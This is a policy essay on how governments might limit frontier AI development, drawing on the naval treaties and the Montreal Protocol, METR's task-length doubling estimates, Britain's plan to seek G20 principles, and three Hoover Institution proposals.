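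Governments have used reciprocal triggers before, making their own limits depend on what other countries do. The naval treaty that Britain, France and the United States signed in 1936 limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but raised the limit to 16 if Japan or Italy had not accepted it by April 1937. Japan refused, so the limit rose. The European Union promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 20 per cent by 2020, and by 30 per cent if other developed countries made comparable cuts. It never adopted the higher target, partly because governments could keep disputing what counted as "comparable".

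An AI law would therefore have to settle several details in advance:

- **What counts as a match.** Two compute limits are easy to compare, but China could copy the American text and then exempt its military laboratories, or the reverse.
- **Who decides.** A president might certify Chinese compliance to help a trade deal, or deny it during a quarrel over Taiwan. A technical body would be less exposed to such pressures.
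- **When the limit tightens.** If each country waits for the other's tighter limit to take effect, neither limit ever will. Both should take effect on the same day, once both laws have passed.
- **What follows a breach.** The loose limit should return, but only after enough time to rule out a false alarm.

Matching national laws would avoid a ratification vote in the US Senate, but they would be easier to repeal than a treaty, and each government would still need evidence that the other was enforcing its law. A law that set no limit until a rival acted would be little more than an offer to negotiate.

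### How governments protected the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans. In 1980 the European Community capped its capacity to produce CFCs and required spray cans to use 30 per cent less of them. World production fell for several years but was rising again by the mid-1980s as other uses grew.

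At first, these national rules made a treaty harder to agree on. The United States and its allies wanted a worldwide ban on CFC spray cans, while the Europeans wanted a worldwide cap on production capacity. Each side already had the rule it was proposing, so it would have had to change almost nothing. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 contained no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later tightened this to a nearly complete phase-out.

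The threat of a national law gave American CFC manufacturers a reason to want a treaty. They had fought further rules for a decade, but in 1986 their main lobby group began supporting international limits on the growth of production. An environmental group had sued the US government, which had to decide by a court-approved deadline whether to regulate CFCs further. The companies feared new American rules that foreign competitors would escape.

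Regulation also helped produce the CFC substitutes that made complying with the treaty affordable. DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, cut back its search for substitutes around 1981, when new rules looked unlikely. In 1986 it said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, so the company could survive losing them.

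The treaty's ban on trading CFCs with non-members made it costly to stay out, and members could also refuse refrigerators and other goods that contained CFCs. In 1990 the members agreed on a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

| | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of acting alone | About $1.4 trillion for the United States, at a cost of $21 billion, by a US government estimate of 1988 | A delay that depends on the country's lead and how much rivals copy |
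| Substitutes | Other chemicals that did the same jobs | Existing models, which cannot do everything that a more capable one could |
| Gain from cheating | Slightly cheaper foam and refrigerators | Possibly a military advantage |
| Trade measures | Bans on chemicals and the goods that contained them | Bans on chips, which do not stop anyone from copying weights |
| Companies' stake | A small share of revenue for the largest producer | Most of the business for OpenAI and Anthropic |

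CFCs were also easier to monitor than AI training, because they end up in the atmosphere, where any country can measure them, and no such measurement would reveal a secret training run. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, although all members should have stopped producing it by 2010. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

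The ozone case therefore supports using the threat of domestic rules to win companies over to an international agreement. It gives less reason to expect rivals to follow a country that restricts AI by itself, because the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had. Other governments also did not have to fear that a country secretly using CFCs would gain a military advantage over them.

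### Eighteen months and five doublings

Whichever comes first, a limit on AI may arrive too late. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. They measure length by the time a skilled person would need, and count a model as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. The 18-month wait in the SAFE AI draft would allow five doublings, a 32-fold increase. The best public models can now do tasks of up to 27 hours, so if the trend held, they would reach 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work, before most of that law took effect.

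Being able to complete tasks 32 times as long does not make a model 32 times as capable or dangerous. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, each doubling seems to add about the same difficulty, but few tests cover tasks that take people months.

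The doubling time is more reliable than the task lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about how long people need for METR's tasks. The doubling time never changed by as much as 10 per cent, whereas the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10 per cent error in the 3.6-month figure would put the growth over 18 months between 23-fold and 47-fold. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for its harder tasks, but this has not been tested.

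The next table applies the same doubling time to past treaties.

| Treaty | First formal talks to signature | Doublings in that time | Signature to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 3 months | Fewer than 1 | 18 months |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 9 months | 2.5 | 15 months |
| New START, 2010 | 11 months | 3 | 10 months |
| SALT I, 1972 | 30 months | 8 | 4 months |
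| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 57 months | 16 | 2 months |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | 72 months | 20 | 6 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | About 150 months | About 40 | 51 months |

These figures leave out the years before formal talks began. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* that the United States and the Soviet Union took 18 years to reach their first nuclear agreement, the Limited Test Ban Treaty, and did so only after the worst of their confrontation had passed. At today's rate, 18 years would allow 60 doublings.

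National laws can be slow too. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models until August 2026, 64 months (about 18 doublings) later. California was much quicker with SB 53, a disclosure law that took effect about a year after a state senator introduced it.

The three quickest treaties did not need new inspection methods. The Washington treaty had no inspections, the Montreal Protocol relied on members' own reports, and New START adapted methods from an earlier treaty. The INF Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention took longer, partly because negotiators had to design intrusive inspections. Politics also caused delays, such as when the Soviet Union walked out of the INF talks for more than a year. National regulators could shorten talks on an AI treaty by testing inspection methods first.

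### Britain waits for the G20

Britain has chosen to seek international principles before it writes its own AI bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that he wants the G20 to agree on the Manchester Compact at its November 2027 summit, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain has no timetable for a domestic bill. A committee on human rights had called for one in September, but the government replied that existing regulators would continue to have a role.

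At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can do would grow tenfold in the year before the summit. Burnham acknowledged that governments might have to start introducing safeguards sooner. He also read out a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which believes, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (Byrne 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

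International agreement may take longer than Burnham hopes. In September, hours before he called for a single set of global principles at the United Nations, Trump told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Putting international agreement first may also reflect disagreement at home. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go.

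Waiting for a treaty makes more sense for Britain than it would for the United States, because a British limit would apply to few frontier developers. The main one is Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. The independent checks that Burnham wants might place experts inside developers' laboratories. But Parliament could require this of DeepMind without anyone else's consent, and Britain could then show the G20 how the checks work in practice.

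### Détente, transparency or coalition defence

Three papers from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, agree that AI poses serious dangers but recommend different first steps.

Ferguson wants a deal between the United States and China. Soviet leaders would not discuss limits on their missiles until they had caught up, but he thinks China should negotiate now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable to an American attack. He fears that without a deal, China might try to take control of Taiwan and its chip factories before it falls further behind. He proposes that the two countries stop others from acquiring models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. He also wants companies to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

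China's weakness could also make it refuse a deal that would lock in America's lead, as the Soviet Union did. Neither of Ferguson's proposals limits training. They would keep dangerous models away from criminals and other states, but American and Chinese developers could go on building stronger models in private. To slow development, the deal would also need a ceiling or pacing rule.

Koonin would start with domestic measures. He wants developers to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to share them confidentially with a government body. Officials could then require fixes before a problem became a public crisis. He would also spend public money on protecting infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks and on interpretability research, which tries to determine what a model has learned and how it will behave. He would pattern narrow international agreements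 on the screening of synthetic DNA orders, where a few suppliers can check for dangerous sequences without holding back much useful research.

Koonin wants American developers to stay ahead, so he does not try to slow them. He also doubts that any government could sustain a limit on development, because doctors, farmers and teachers would want better AI. He argues that public opposition is mostly about how people use AI. But in a poll that Ferguson cites, two-thirds of Americans aged 18 to 29 said they would prefer AI to advance more slowly. They might change their minds if a limit delayed a medical treatment they needed, so Koonin could still be right to doubt that support would last.

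Zelikow and his co-authors, who include Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, would begin with a defensive coalition of the United States, Britain and other allies. Its members would study what hostile states could do with the most advanced models, partly by building dangerous models themselves under tight security, and then develop countermeasures. A wider group of countries that supply chips and other AI hardware could attach safety conditions to their exports. China could join this group if it set up its own AI safety institute.

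Zelikow and colleagues consider formal arms control premature, because companies control the technology and governments have not yet worked out what threatens them. The coalition's research could later help negotiators decide which capabilities to limit. In the meantime, the coalition might speed up development, because it would need models at least as capable as a rival's. China might also mistake its secret work on dangerous models for a weapons programme, just as outsiders struggle to tell defensive research on germ weapons from research to build them.

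| Strategy | Likely effect on the pace of development | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Ferguson's détente | Small, unless the deal also limits training | China agrees to give notice of training runs or let inspectors count chips while it is still behind |
| Koonin's transparency and resilience | Small | Trial inspections keep missing hidden data centres, while defenders fix software flaws faster than attackers exploit them |
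| Zelikow's coalition defence | None, or an increase | Government tests find threats that companies have missed, early enough to prepare countermeasures |

Some of this evidence could come soon. Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate that other developers will match Mythos within six to 18 months of its announcement. If software makers fix the flaws Mythos can find before then, the case for relying on defence will be stronger. If attackers exploit those flaws first, governments will have more reason to limit the next generation of models before anyone trains it.

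The United States could test Ferguson's assumption about China by proposing advance notice of large training runs. If China accepted, that would suggest it is willing to negotiate while it is behind. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because China might refuse only to hide its shortage of chips.
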